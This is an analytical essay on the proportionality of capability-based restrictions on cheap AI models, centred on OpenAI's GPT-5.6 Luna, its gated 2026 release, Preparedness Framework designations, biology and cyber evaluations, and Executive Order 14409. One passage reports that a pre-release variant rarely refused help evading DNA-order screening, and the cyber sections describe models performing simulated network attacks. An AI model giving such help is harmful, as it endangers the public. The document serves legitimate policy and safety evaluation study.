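# Proportionality of capability-based restrictions on cheap general-purpose AI models

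## The GPT-5.6 release and the four questions of a proportionality test

Some AI models can help a person break into computer systems or make progress towards a biological weapon. Developers, and more recently the US government, have held back models that they judged good enough at such tasks. A restriction limits who may use a model or what the model will do for them, and it can be as small as a blocked request or as large as a withheld release. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model is to receive extra safeguards or limits. Such thresholds are based on ability alone, regardless of size or price, so a small model that people use to summarise their email can cross the same threshold as the most powerful model its developer sells. Restricting the small model is proportionate if the harm prevented justifies what lawful users lose. Courts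 have long applied that standard to other kinds of restriction, and it can also be applied to a model release from the summer of 2026.

### The preview of 26 June and the release of 9 July

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a family of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast and affordable one. Each is a model tier, a member of the family with its own size, speed and price. OpenAI charges software developers by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. A million tokens of input cost $5 with Sol, $2.50 with Terra and $1 with Luna; a million tokens of output cost $30, $15 and $6. At those rates, summarizing a 5,000-token report in 500 tokens would cost 0.8 cents with Luna and 4 cents with Sol.

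By September, Luna's promotional price had fallen to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a news item that restates OpenAI's announcement. Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, arrived on 22 September at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The output price of the cheapest tier had fallen to a twelfth of its June level in under three months.

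For the first thirteen days, though, hardly anyone could buy any of the three. The preview included around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to hold back the release. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

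Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's public wording was milder, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) relays the company's account that it supplies names and the government gives feedback. That feedback amounts to a veto if OpenAI never serves a customer to whom officials object. None of these accounts mentions a company that officials turned down, so it remains unclear how strictly they limited access in practice.

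The arrangement had no legal force; OpenAI had complied with a request. Cybersecurity Dive contrasted this with the treatment of its rival Anthropic. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had issued a binding order requiring Anthropic to keep its Mythos and Fable models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic had responded by cutting off almost all of its customers. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought a staggered release possible but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the list to start at about 20.

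OpenAI also objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The company said it went along because cooperation looked like the quickest way to a general release while the administration worked out the vetting procedure that President Trump had called for on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. OpenAI is an interested party, since delay costs it sales, but its point about defenders holds regardless. If the people who repair software cannot use a tool that finds flaws, the restriction partly undermines the security it should protect.

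All three models went on general release on 9 July. Before then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, had run further tests while OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington to answer questions. A source described the result to Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), as a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies. Altman credited a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration for "many changes", as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the official was right, the restriction was OpenAI's own decision and OpenAI owes the justification for it. Altman's memo suggests otherwise. Because the two parties disagree, anyone judging the restriction first has to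 decide whose it was.

### Whether the request covered the cheap models

Officials in Washington were worried about the most capable end of the GPT-5.6 range. A source told Axios that they stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and the administration wanted to be sure that models that capable had adequate safeguards. Sol was the only model in the new family that OpenAI compared with Mythos on a test of hacking skill, but Luna remained under the same restrictions.

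Officials may have asked for all three models to be restricted, or OpenAI may have chosen to keep the family together. No published account quotes the request, so the evidence does not settle which. Before the launch, Axios described the request as covering "GPT-5.6", with no distinction between tiers, and on launch day it reported that OpenAI was limiting all three versions at the government's behest. Cybersecurity Dive gave the fullest sequence, reporting that OpenAI previewed Sol, Terra and Luna for federal agencies and that the government then asked it not to release the tools publicly. That suggests a request about the whole family, but the outlet was paraphrasing OpenAI's post, which is vaguer. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) described a restriction on Sol and did not mention the other two.

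Most likely, officials saw all three models and treated GPT-5.6 as a single release, and neither side discussed Luna separately. No account mentions a proposal to release Luna first. This is a guess based on what the accounts leave out, and a copy of the request could prove it wrong.

A developer can make a reasonable safety case for delaying a whole model family together. If Luna can do much of what Sol can do, people who cannot get Sol will turn to Luna, and restricting Sol alone will achieve little. That case depends on how capable Luna is, and a developer may also have commercial reasons to launch three products on one day. Whatever the reason, the delay kept prospective customers from using Luna for thirteen days.

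### Designation and restriction

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, which has a threshold named High and a more severe one named Critical. A designation is the formal finding that a model's capabilities have reached a threshold. A restriction is a decision about how to respond, and the history of Luna shows how much the two can differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report for the June preview, designated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, contains the same designations. On 6 August, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT and, in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), designated both as High in the same two domains. That day it also made Luna the default model for non-paying ChatGPT users, with unlimited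 text chats (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Luna's designation in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry | Who could use Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | High in both | About 20 companies |
| 9 July | High in both | The general public |
| 6 August | High in both | Also every free ChatGPT user, by default |

The designation did not change, so it cannot by itself explain the June gate. OpenAI's framework allows a High model to go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Those safeguards are also restrictions, though milder and longer-lasting than the gate, and they can differ by tier. In July OpenAI reported new detectors that monitor internal model activity on Sol and Terra but not on Luna. Someone could accept Luna's High designation and still think the June gate was excessive, or doubt the designation without objecting to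 the light filters that came with it.

To decide on a designation, developers test a model and compare its scores with an indicative threshold, a score they treat as a sign, but not proof, that the model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI reported that the August version of Luna passed the indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, the same number as Sol. Scores depend on reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses to reason before it answers, which anyone can raise at extra cost. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities at the maximum setting, while most people use its models at much lower ones. Some rules instead sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute tracks the scale of the training effort more closely than it tracks what the model can do. Executive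 Order 14409 uses ability, defining a covered frontier model as one whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold.

Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users abilities that are blocked for everyone else. OpenAI, for example, reserves its models' most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders". Overblocking means refusing or interrupting legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. OpenAI warned in June that its safeguards "may occasionally intervene on legitimate work", especially where attack and defence look alike at first.

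### The four questions

Courts in many countries judge limits on rights by a test of proportionality. The UK Supreme Court gave a much-cited version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The British government had ordered financial firms to stop all business with an Iranian bank, on the ground that the bank helped to finance Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed, one of the judges, broke the test into four questions:

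1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to that objective?
3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have done the job without an unacceptable loss of effect?
4. Fair balance: do the measure's effects on the people it touches outweigh the objective, counting the objective only so far as the measure advances it?

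A majority of the court ruled against the government. The Treasury had singled out one bank without justifying why it treated that bank differently from others that had similar access to the market and posed the same danger. A restriction on one AI model while comparable models stay on sale is open to the same objection. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, raised that objection in June about Anthropic's Fable. The Journal reported that he had reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found only risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, also posed.

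For Luna, the legitimate aim is easy to establish, since nobody disputes that preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons is worth some sacrifice. Suitability depends on whether attackers without Luna are any worse off, which is a hard factual question. Necessity is difficult for defenders of the June gate to show, because thirteen days later OpenAI sold the same family to everyone with filters in place. Their best answer is that the filters were not ready in June. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers still had two weeks of attacks on the safeguards to carry out. The main points of the July system card also include a more cautious setting for Sol's cyber filters, which those of the June card do not. This is decent evidence that delaying Sol was useful. It is weaker evidence for delaying Luna, because Luna, the cheapest model, could have been released in June while Sol, the flagship,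 was held until July.

A restriction can pass the first three questions and fail the last if it works and no less restrictive measure would work as well, but its harms outweigh its benefits. People who argue about AI restrictions often stop at suitability, as if any reduction in risk were enough to justify a restriction.

Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law before its proportionality is considered. The June arrangement would look weak by that standard. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government's conduct was "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Roytburg and Nolan cited critics who pointed out that the arrangement had no published criteria and no appeal. Without stated reasons, outsiders cannot check the government's answer to any of the four questions.

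American courts do not use the four-part test, but free speech law has similar doctrines. Under the strictest form of review, a law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive means would serve. This requirement resembles the necessity question. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a law that has some valid uses if it also forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to those uses. An AI filter would raise a similar problem if it stopped a handful of attackers but also blocked a great many students and programmers. Neither doctrine has a separate final stage for fair balance, and how far either applies to AI model access is contested.

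All these tests bind public authorities. A company does not have to show a court that its refusal to sell a product is proportionate, so the four questions are a guide to judgement, not law, for OpenAI's own filters and arguably for the June gate.

### A working formula

The comparison at the heart of the test fits into one line. Compared with the next milder option, a restriction is worth its cost only if

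H × e × (1 − s) > C

H is the expected yearly harm from misuse under the milder option, and e is the share of that misuse that the restriction blocks. The share of blocked misuse that continues through substitution is s, where substitution means that blocked users switch to another model or tool that serves them about as well. C is the extra yearly cost to lawful users, in the same unit as H. The restriction blocks harm worth H × e, but a fraction s of that harm returns through substitution, so the restriction prevents harm worth H × e × (1 − s).

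As a hypothetical example, suppose that misuse of a model under ordinary filters would do $100 million of harm a year (H), that a stricter gate would block half of it, and that the gate would cost lawful users $20 million. If a fifth of the blocked misuse moves elsewhere (s = 0.2), the gate prevents $40 million of harm and is worth having, but if four fifths moves, it prevents only $10 million and is not. The gate breaks even at s = 0.6. The formula can also be solved for H: if four fifths of the blocked misuse moves elsewhere, H would have to reach $200 million for the gate to break even. This is often more useful to a reader who has no idea of the true value of H, because it shows how much harm a supporter of the restriction has to believe in.

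Two concepts from the study of AI risk fit into this expression. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it, and it is one of the things that determine H. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. It corresponds roughly to H × (1 − s), the part of the harm that would not happen by other means. Stamos's complaint about Fable amounts to a claim that s is close to 1. Small errors in s matter a great deal when it is that high, since an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the benefit of a restriction.

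The next milder option to the June gate was a general release with filters, so H should include only the misuse that would have got past those filters. Comparing a gate with the next milder option also requires a separate calculation for each tier. Suppose a gate around a whole family prevents $40 million of harm from the flagship at a cost of $10 million, and $1 million of harm from the cheapest model at a cost of $15 million. The gate as a whole looks justified, with $41 million of benefit against $25 million of cost, but releasing the cheapest model would save its users $15 million and add only $1 million of harm. Releasing it would be the better policy unless so many of the flagship's blocked users switched to it that they did another $14 million of damage. This substitution within the family is the earlier safety argument for bundling, and a developer could measure it.

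The formula has serious limits. None of its four quantities is known with any precision, and e and s have to be weighted by harm, because a gate that stops a thousand people who would do little damage but misses one capable group has prevented very little harm. C is also hard to define. It includes the flaws that defenders would have found and fixed with the model, and some of those flaws will later cause harm.

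The formula is hardest to apply to rare catastrophes. A biological attack that cost the world $10 trillion would add $100 million a year to H if its yearly probability were one in 100,000, but only $1 million if it were one in 10 million. No test of a model can distinguish these probabilities, yet for a cheap model the choice between them may determine the result. In biology, the formula is therefore mostly useful for showing what a restriction assumes about the probability of catastrophe. Cyberattacks are more frequent and leave more evidence, so estimates of their harm are more likely to be testable.

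Finally, courts consider rights as well as total benefits and harms. In the British case, the bank only had to show that the government had treated it differently from others without a good reason, not that its losses exceeded the benefit to national security. A restriction may do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to the people it harms, for instance if they can afford only the cheapest model.

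## How developers define a dangerous level of capability and test for it

OpenAI designated Luna as High under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it had written more than a year before the model came out. The framework sets thresholds for ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI began revising the framework in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it judged GPT-5.6 by the April 2025 version.

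### What counts as High or Critical

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, or if it can operate laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human help.

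OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not name an attacker. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's concern at this level is an increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen. The Critical threshold covers more severe attacks. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

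The framework lets OpenAI sell a High model with adequate safeguards, but calls for the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticised the High threshold for cyber as vague. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, because AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it replaced them. The vagueness matters especially for small models, because whether a model near the threshold meets it depends on how OpenAI interprets its own wording, while few doubt that a flagship model finds flaws that matter in practice.

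The baseline is the most important part of the biology threshold for judging proportionality. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Someone deciding whether to restrict Luna in 2026 needs to know its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds beyond the models and search tools people can already use. The High designation doesn't measure this, because a small model could meet the 2021 standard even if a dozen free models would help a novice equally well.

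OpenAI does consider marginal risk later, when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, takes into account the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor.

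Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents, which they revise often. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the lower weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covered models that could substantially help state programmes that already had expert teams. A model that crossed the lower threshold moved from AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's ordinary standard, to Level 3, which has stronger filters and better protection against theft. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks in that version but listed them as an ability to investigate further.

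Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the biology threshold if it could help actors with low to medium resources, and the cyber threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks. In both cases, the help had to be enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The previous version, from February 2025, set a more concrete cyber threshold, which a model reached if it cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack at least tenfold.

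None of these thresholds depends on a model's size, price or number of users, though size can matter when a developer decides which models to test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, and it measured the gap partly in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when it distils a small model, or trains it on a larger model's output, if the larger model is below the High threshold. This exemption does not apply if the larger model has reached that threshold.

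OpenAI's framework considers the attacker's costs. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it enables a severe harm that was not previously possible at that scale, for those attackers or at that cost. By this reasoning, a low price counts against a model, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with it.

### From threat model to designation

OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and what currently stops them. For biology, it assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill. In particular, they lack tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down, and they cannot work out why an experiment has failed. An attacker would repeatedly need tailored help with these problems, so it is reasonable to test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work.

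OpenAI tests for the threshold indirectly, because no developer can ask novices to make a weapon. Its proxy tests are mostly written questions about laboratory problems, and it compares the model's scores with those of scientists. Trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work test the threshold more directly, but they are slow, and OpenAI relied on earlier trials for GPT-5.6.

The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. The aim is to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

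OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each proxy test in advance. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper study. It also considers other evidence, such as how sound each test is. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the safeguards the group recommends, and a board committee oversees the process.

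### The four biology tests

OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold in biology on the GPT-5.6 family.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, choose every true statement | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, short answer | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
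| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

The virology test is the most convincing of the four. Virologists working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones, so a random guess succeeds about one time in sixteen even when there are only four statements. Experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the threshold at about the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and Sol exceeded it by more than 24 points. OpenAI reported that every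 model in the comparison passed, including Luna.

Every model failed ProtocolQA. This test uses well-known published laboratory procedures with a serious error introduced into each. Given a description of the bad result, the test-taker must propose a fix. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its errors are subtler and its procedures, which scientists had used themselves, are not available online. As expected, people found it harder, with the 80th-percentile expert scoring 36.4% on it and 54% on ProtocolQA. Sol, however, did slightly better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA. Differences in marking may explain some of this, but the reversal suggests that the two tests do not measure one underlying skill that experts and models share.

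The human comparison groups are also small. With twelve scientists, the 80th percentile falls around the third-best person, so a different group of twelve could have moved the TroubleshootingBench threshold by several points. Sol's margin of 11.6 points is probably large enough that this wouldn't change its result.

Terra's margin on the tacit-knowledge test is much smaller. OpenAI built this test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and its 60 questions cover all five stages of making a biological weapon. The 80% threshold is 48 correct answers, and Terra's 84.1% is between 50 and 51. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of Terra's score is nearly five points, which is more than its 4.1-point lead over the threshold.

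That score also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Models sometimes refuse these questions or answer only in part, so OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every such response as correct, to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge. This adjustment raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, from 65% to 83.8%, which changed a clear failure into a pass. Counting refusals as correct is sensible for an upper estimate, since an attacker may find a way around them, but nobody knows how many of those questions the model would have answered correctly.

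OpenAI counted three of the four tests as passed and concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat all three models as High in biology. It added that two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning they can no longer measure improvement. On both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, the new models scored below their predecessor, GPT-5.5, though OpenAI thought the differences could be noise. It is odd for a test to level off at 48%, since about half the marks are still available. Some questions may have disputed answers, or models in general may have stopped improving at this task.

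As a test saturates, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being above the High threshold before testing, and that any model above the threshold would pass. If one in five models below the threshold would also pass, a pass raises the probability to 36%. If four in five would, a pass raises it only to 12%. In either case, a failure lowers it to zero. An easy test can therefore clear a model that fails it, but a pass is little evidence of danger. As models improve, a test that once cleared most of them eventually clears none, even without new evidence that a novice could use one to make a weapon.

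By the same reasoning, the ProtocolQA failure could matter more than the three-to-one count suggests. If fixing common procedures is essential to a novice's success, the failure should weigh heavily in the model's favour; otherwise, even a pass would have meant little. OpenAI published the count and its conclusion but no rule connecting them.

Luna's results are harder to assess than Sol's because, for each test, the text of the system card gives a figure only for the best model in the new family. The other models' results appear only in charts. OpenAI's count of three passes applies to the family as a whole, and its August figures for an updated Luna support that count. However, the count gives little indication of whether Luna passed comfortably or barely.

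OpenAI used three biological design tests to assess whether its models had reached the Critical capability level, and Sol fell short on all of them. It scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600 at predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, 7.6% against 30% at picking out proteins that bind to a target, and 13.7% against 90% at designing DNA that beats the output of a free design program. The result tables list Sol and some older models but not the cheaper Terra and Luna, yet OpenAI concluded that none of the three models was Critical. That inference is safe on the last two tests, where Sol scored far below the threshold. On the first, it depends on Terra and Luna being no better than Sol, which is likely but not certain because Terra outscored Sol on tacit knowledge.

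### The cyber tests

OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks has three scenarios: a break-in to industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. The attackers in these scenarios are mid-tier states, cyber terrorists and criminal operations, which currently lack some of the skill, staff or money required. OpenAI also wants to stop less skilled individuals and small groups from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. A cheap model would be most useful to these less skilled attackers, because they rely on attacking many targets.

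Two tests are relevant to the High threshold. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI gave the models a Linux computer with common hacking tools and 63 public challenges, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, seldom solved them. Sol scored 96.7%. All three models exceeded the indicative threshold, though Luna scored lower than Terra and GPT-5.5.

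OpenAI needed the harder set because models had mastered the old one. On an earlier capture-the-flag exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Sol has now solved nearly all of the harder set. The challenges are also public, so some solutions may be in the training data, which would inflate every model's score.

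The other High test, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications. The model receives only a general description of the task and has to probe the application from outside, without its source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges, omitting the rest because of technical problems, and averaged the success rate of single attempts over three runs. Its experts regard these flaws as fairly straightforward. OpenAI is interested in consistency because a model that succeeds on the first attempt finds flaws more cheaply and gives defenders fewer failed attempts to notice. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones.

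These results are evidence of an ability to find and exploit flaws, which is one of the two routes to High. They are weaker evidence for the other route, automating whole attacks. OpenAI said that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. If these more capable tiers could not do this, Luna's designation most likely depends on the first route, and on whether success in contests and on straightforward web flaws counts as exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws.

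OpenAI used VulnLMP, an open-ended exercise, to rule out a Critical rating for Sol. The model searches widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for unknown flaws, and can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. A crash is treated as a lead, and counts as a finding only with reproducible proof that it affects security. Sol found credible memory errors and sometimes gained limited control over the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI took these results as evidence that Sol was High, not Critical.

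OpenAI extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna because both are smaller and scored lower on tests such as capture the flag. This is sound, because a weaker model will very probably fail at a task that a stronger model of the same family fails at. But Sol being dangerous is only weak evidence that Luna is, so designating Luna as High requires tests of Luna itself. OpenAI ran some, but they were the simpler ones.

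### Who tested the cheaper tiers

OpenAI reported that the three outside organisations below tested Sol. SecureBio examined two early versions and a variant with its safeguards removed, and recorded its highest scores yet on several expert-level biology tests. It concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with limited computing experience. This finding is serious, but the High threshold concerns uplift to novices. SecureBio's result better fits a separate scenario of concern that OpenAI lists, in which a model helps experts who want to make known threats.

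The security company Irregular found Sol about as good at offensive hacking as GPT-5.5, or slightly better. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, but none of the nine hardest. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Sol in a simulated company network, where it completed a 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack small, weakly defended business networks if it already had a foothold in them and was directed to attack. It cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulation.

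It makes sense to give scarce expert time to the strongest model. If Sol is safe in some respect, Luna probably is too, and one study covers the whole family. But if Sol is dangerous, one study is no longer enough, because someone has to find out how much of the danger the cheaper models share. For Luna, the public evidence on this is mainly OpenAI's own proxy tests.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its assessment of OpenAI's flagship of November 2026. With the system's outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. All the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed, but an outside tester had found a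 weak layer of protection before launch. A similar weakness in a cheap model would matter too, because OpenAI was by then giving models like Luna to every free user.

### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

OpenAI said that Luna reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity. In biology, it said only that the results justified treating the model as High, and that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The label is the same whether a developer has evidence of harm or cannot show that the model is safe, which may mean only that a test has stopped working.

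There is a good argument for precaution all the same. Tests underestimate what users will eventually get out of a model, and instructions for making a pathogen cannot be taken back once someone has them. The possible losses are also lopsided, and the formula from the previous section can express this. Let B be the harm that a restriction prevents, H × e × (1 − s), if the model truly is above the threshold, and p the probability that it is. If the restriction prevents nothing when the model is below the threshold, it is worth its cost C only when

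p × B > C, or p > C / B

Suppose B is $500 million a year. Filters that cost lawful users $5 million are worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is above the threshold. A gate that costs them $100 million is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%. Weak evidence can justify a light measure without justifying a heavy one, so a precautionary designation is a better argument for Luna's filters than for denying almost everyone access to it. The figures are hypothetical, but the conclusion holds for any value of B.

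OpenAI's handling of a stronger model, Astra, shows precaution working well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model, which was still in development. While it gathered more evidence, it tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had designated the model as Critical. The doubt lasted less than four weeks, the burden fell mainly on OpenAI, and the suspicion proved correct by the company's own standard.

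Luna's biology designation has no comparable end point. OpenAI mentioned laboratory studies that might overturn it but did not commit to a date or specify what result would be enough. The August update repeated the designation based on the same kind of test. Customers cannot contest it, because only the developer, or someone with special access, can run the model without its safeguards. Under the principle of proportionality, whoever imposes a limit normally has to justify it, but an open-ended precaution in effect leaves the people it affects to show that the model is not dangerous.

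Critics can also point out that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, unlike a weapon. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered biological and cyber misuse of such models relatively low-stakes for this reason, since small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then act. This argument is persuasive for ordinary cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and leave traces. It is much less persuasive for biology, because a novice's preparations might go unnoticed and the first clear sign of misuse could be an outbreak.

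The High label also becomes less useful as more models receive it. GPT-5.6 was the first family in which OpenAI gave smaller, faster members a High designation in any category. By December 2025, the company was already planning on the assumption that each new model might reach High in cybersecurity. If nearly every new model is High, governments and customers have to look at test scores and safeguards to decide which ones deserve attention.

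### Anthropic's treatment of its smaller models

A developer can take precautions with one tier of model and not with another, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established this. On the same day it released the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2, since tests of that model did not raise the same doubt.

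Anthropic did something similar in October 2025, when it put Claude Haiku 4.5 under Level 2 while its larger models of the time, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, were under Level 3. Haiku 4.5 was a small, fast model that cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, close to Luna's launch price. Anthropic chose Level 2 because its safety tests showed only limited risk that the model would help anyone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

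Haiku 4.5 got lighter treatment because it did worse on the relevant tests, not because it was small. Luna came out nine months later, and by OpenAI's count it passed three of the four tests that might have cleared it. The companies used different tests, so the results cannot show how much more capable Luna was, or whether Anthropic would have placed it under Level 3.

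## How governments decide which models are covered

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own tests and thresholds, but a government that wants to regulate dangerous models needs a general rule to identify them. Executive Order 14409 in the United States relies on tests of what a model can do, while the European Union and some US states use the amount of computation that went into training it. Capability tests can cover any cheap model that performs well, whereas training compute thresholds exempt nearly all cheap models, including any that are dangerous.

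### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show such models to the government before release.

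The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold. The Director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but makes the final decision. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. Developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning how the model scored.

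The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order does not limit how long these partners may have the model to themselves, so the wait before public release can exceed 30 days. GPT-5.6 spent thirteen days at a similar stage, before the framework existed.

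Section 3 covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Luna's High designation in biology therefore does not affect its status under the order. Nor does the order address the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, which is the stronger half of the case for caution about Luna. The order also makes no allowance for a model's size, price or number of users.

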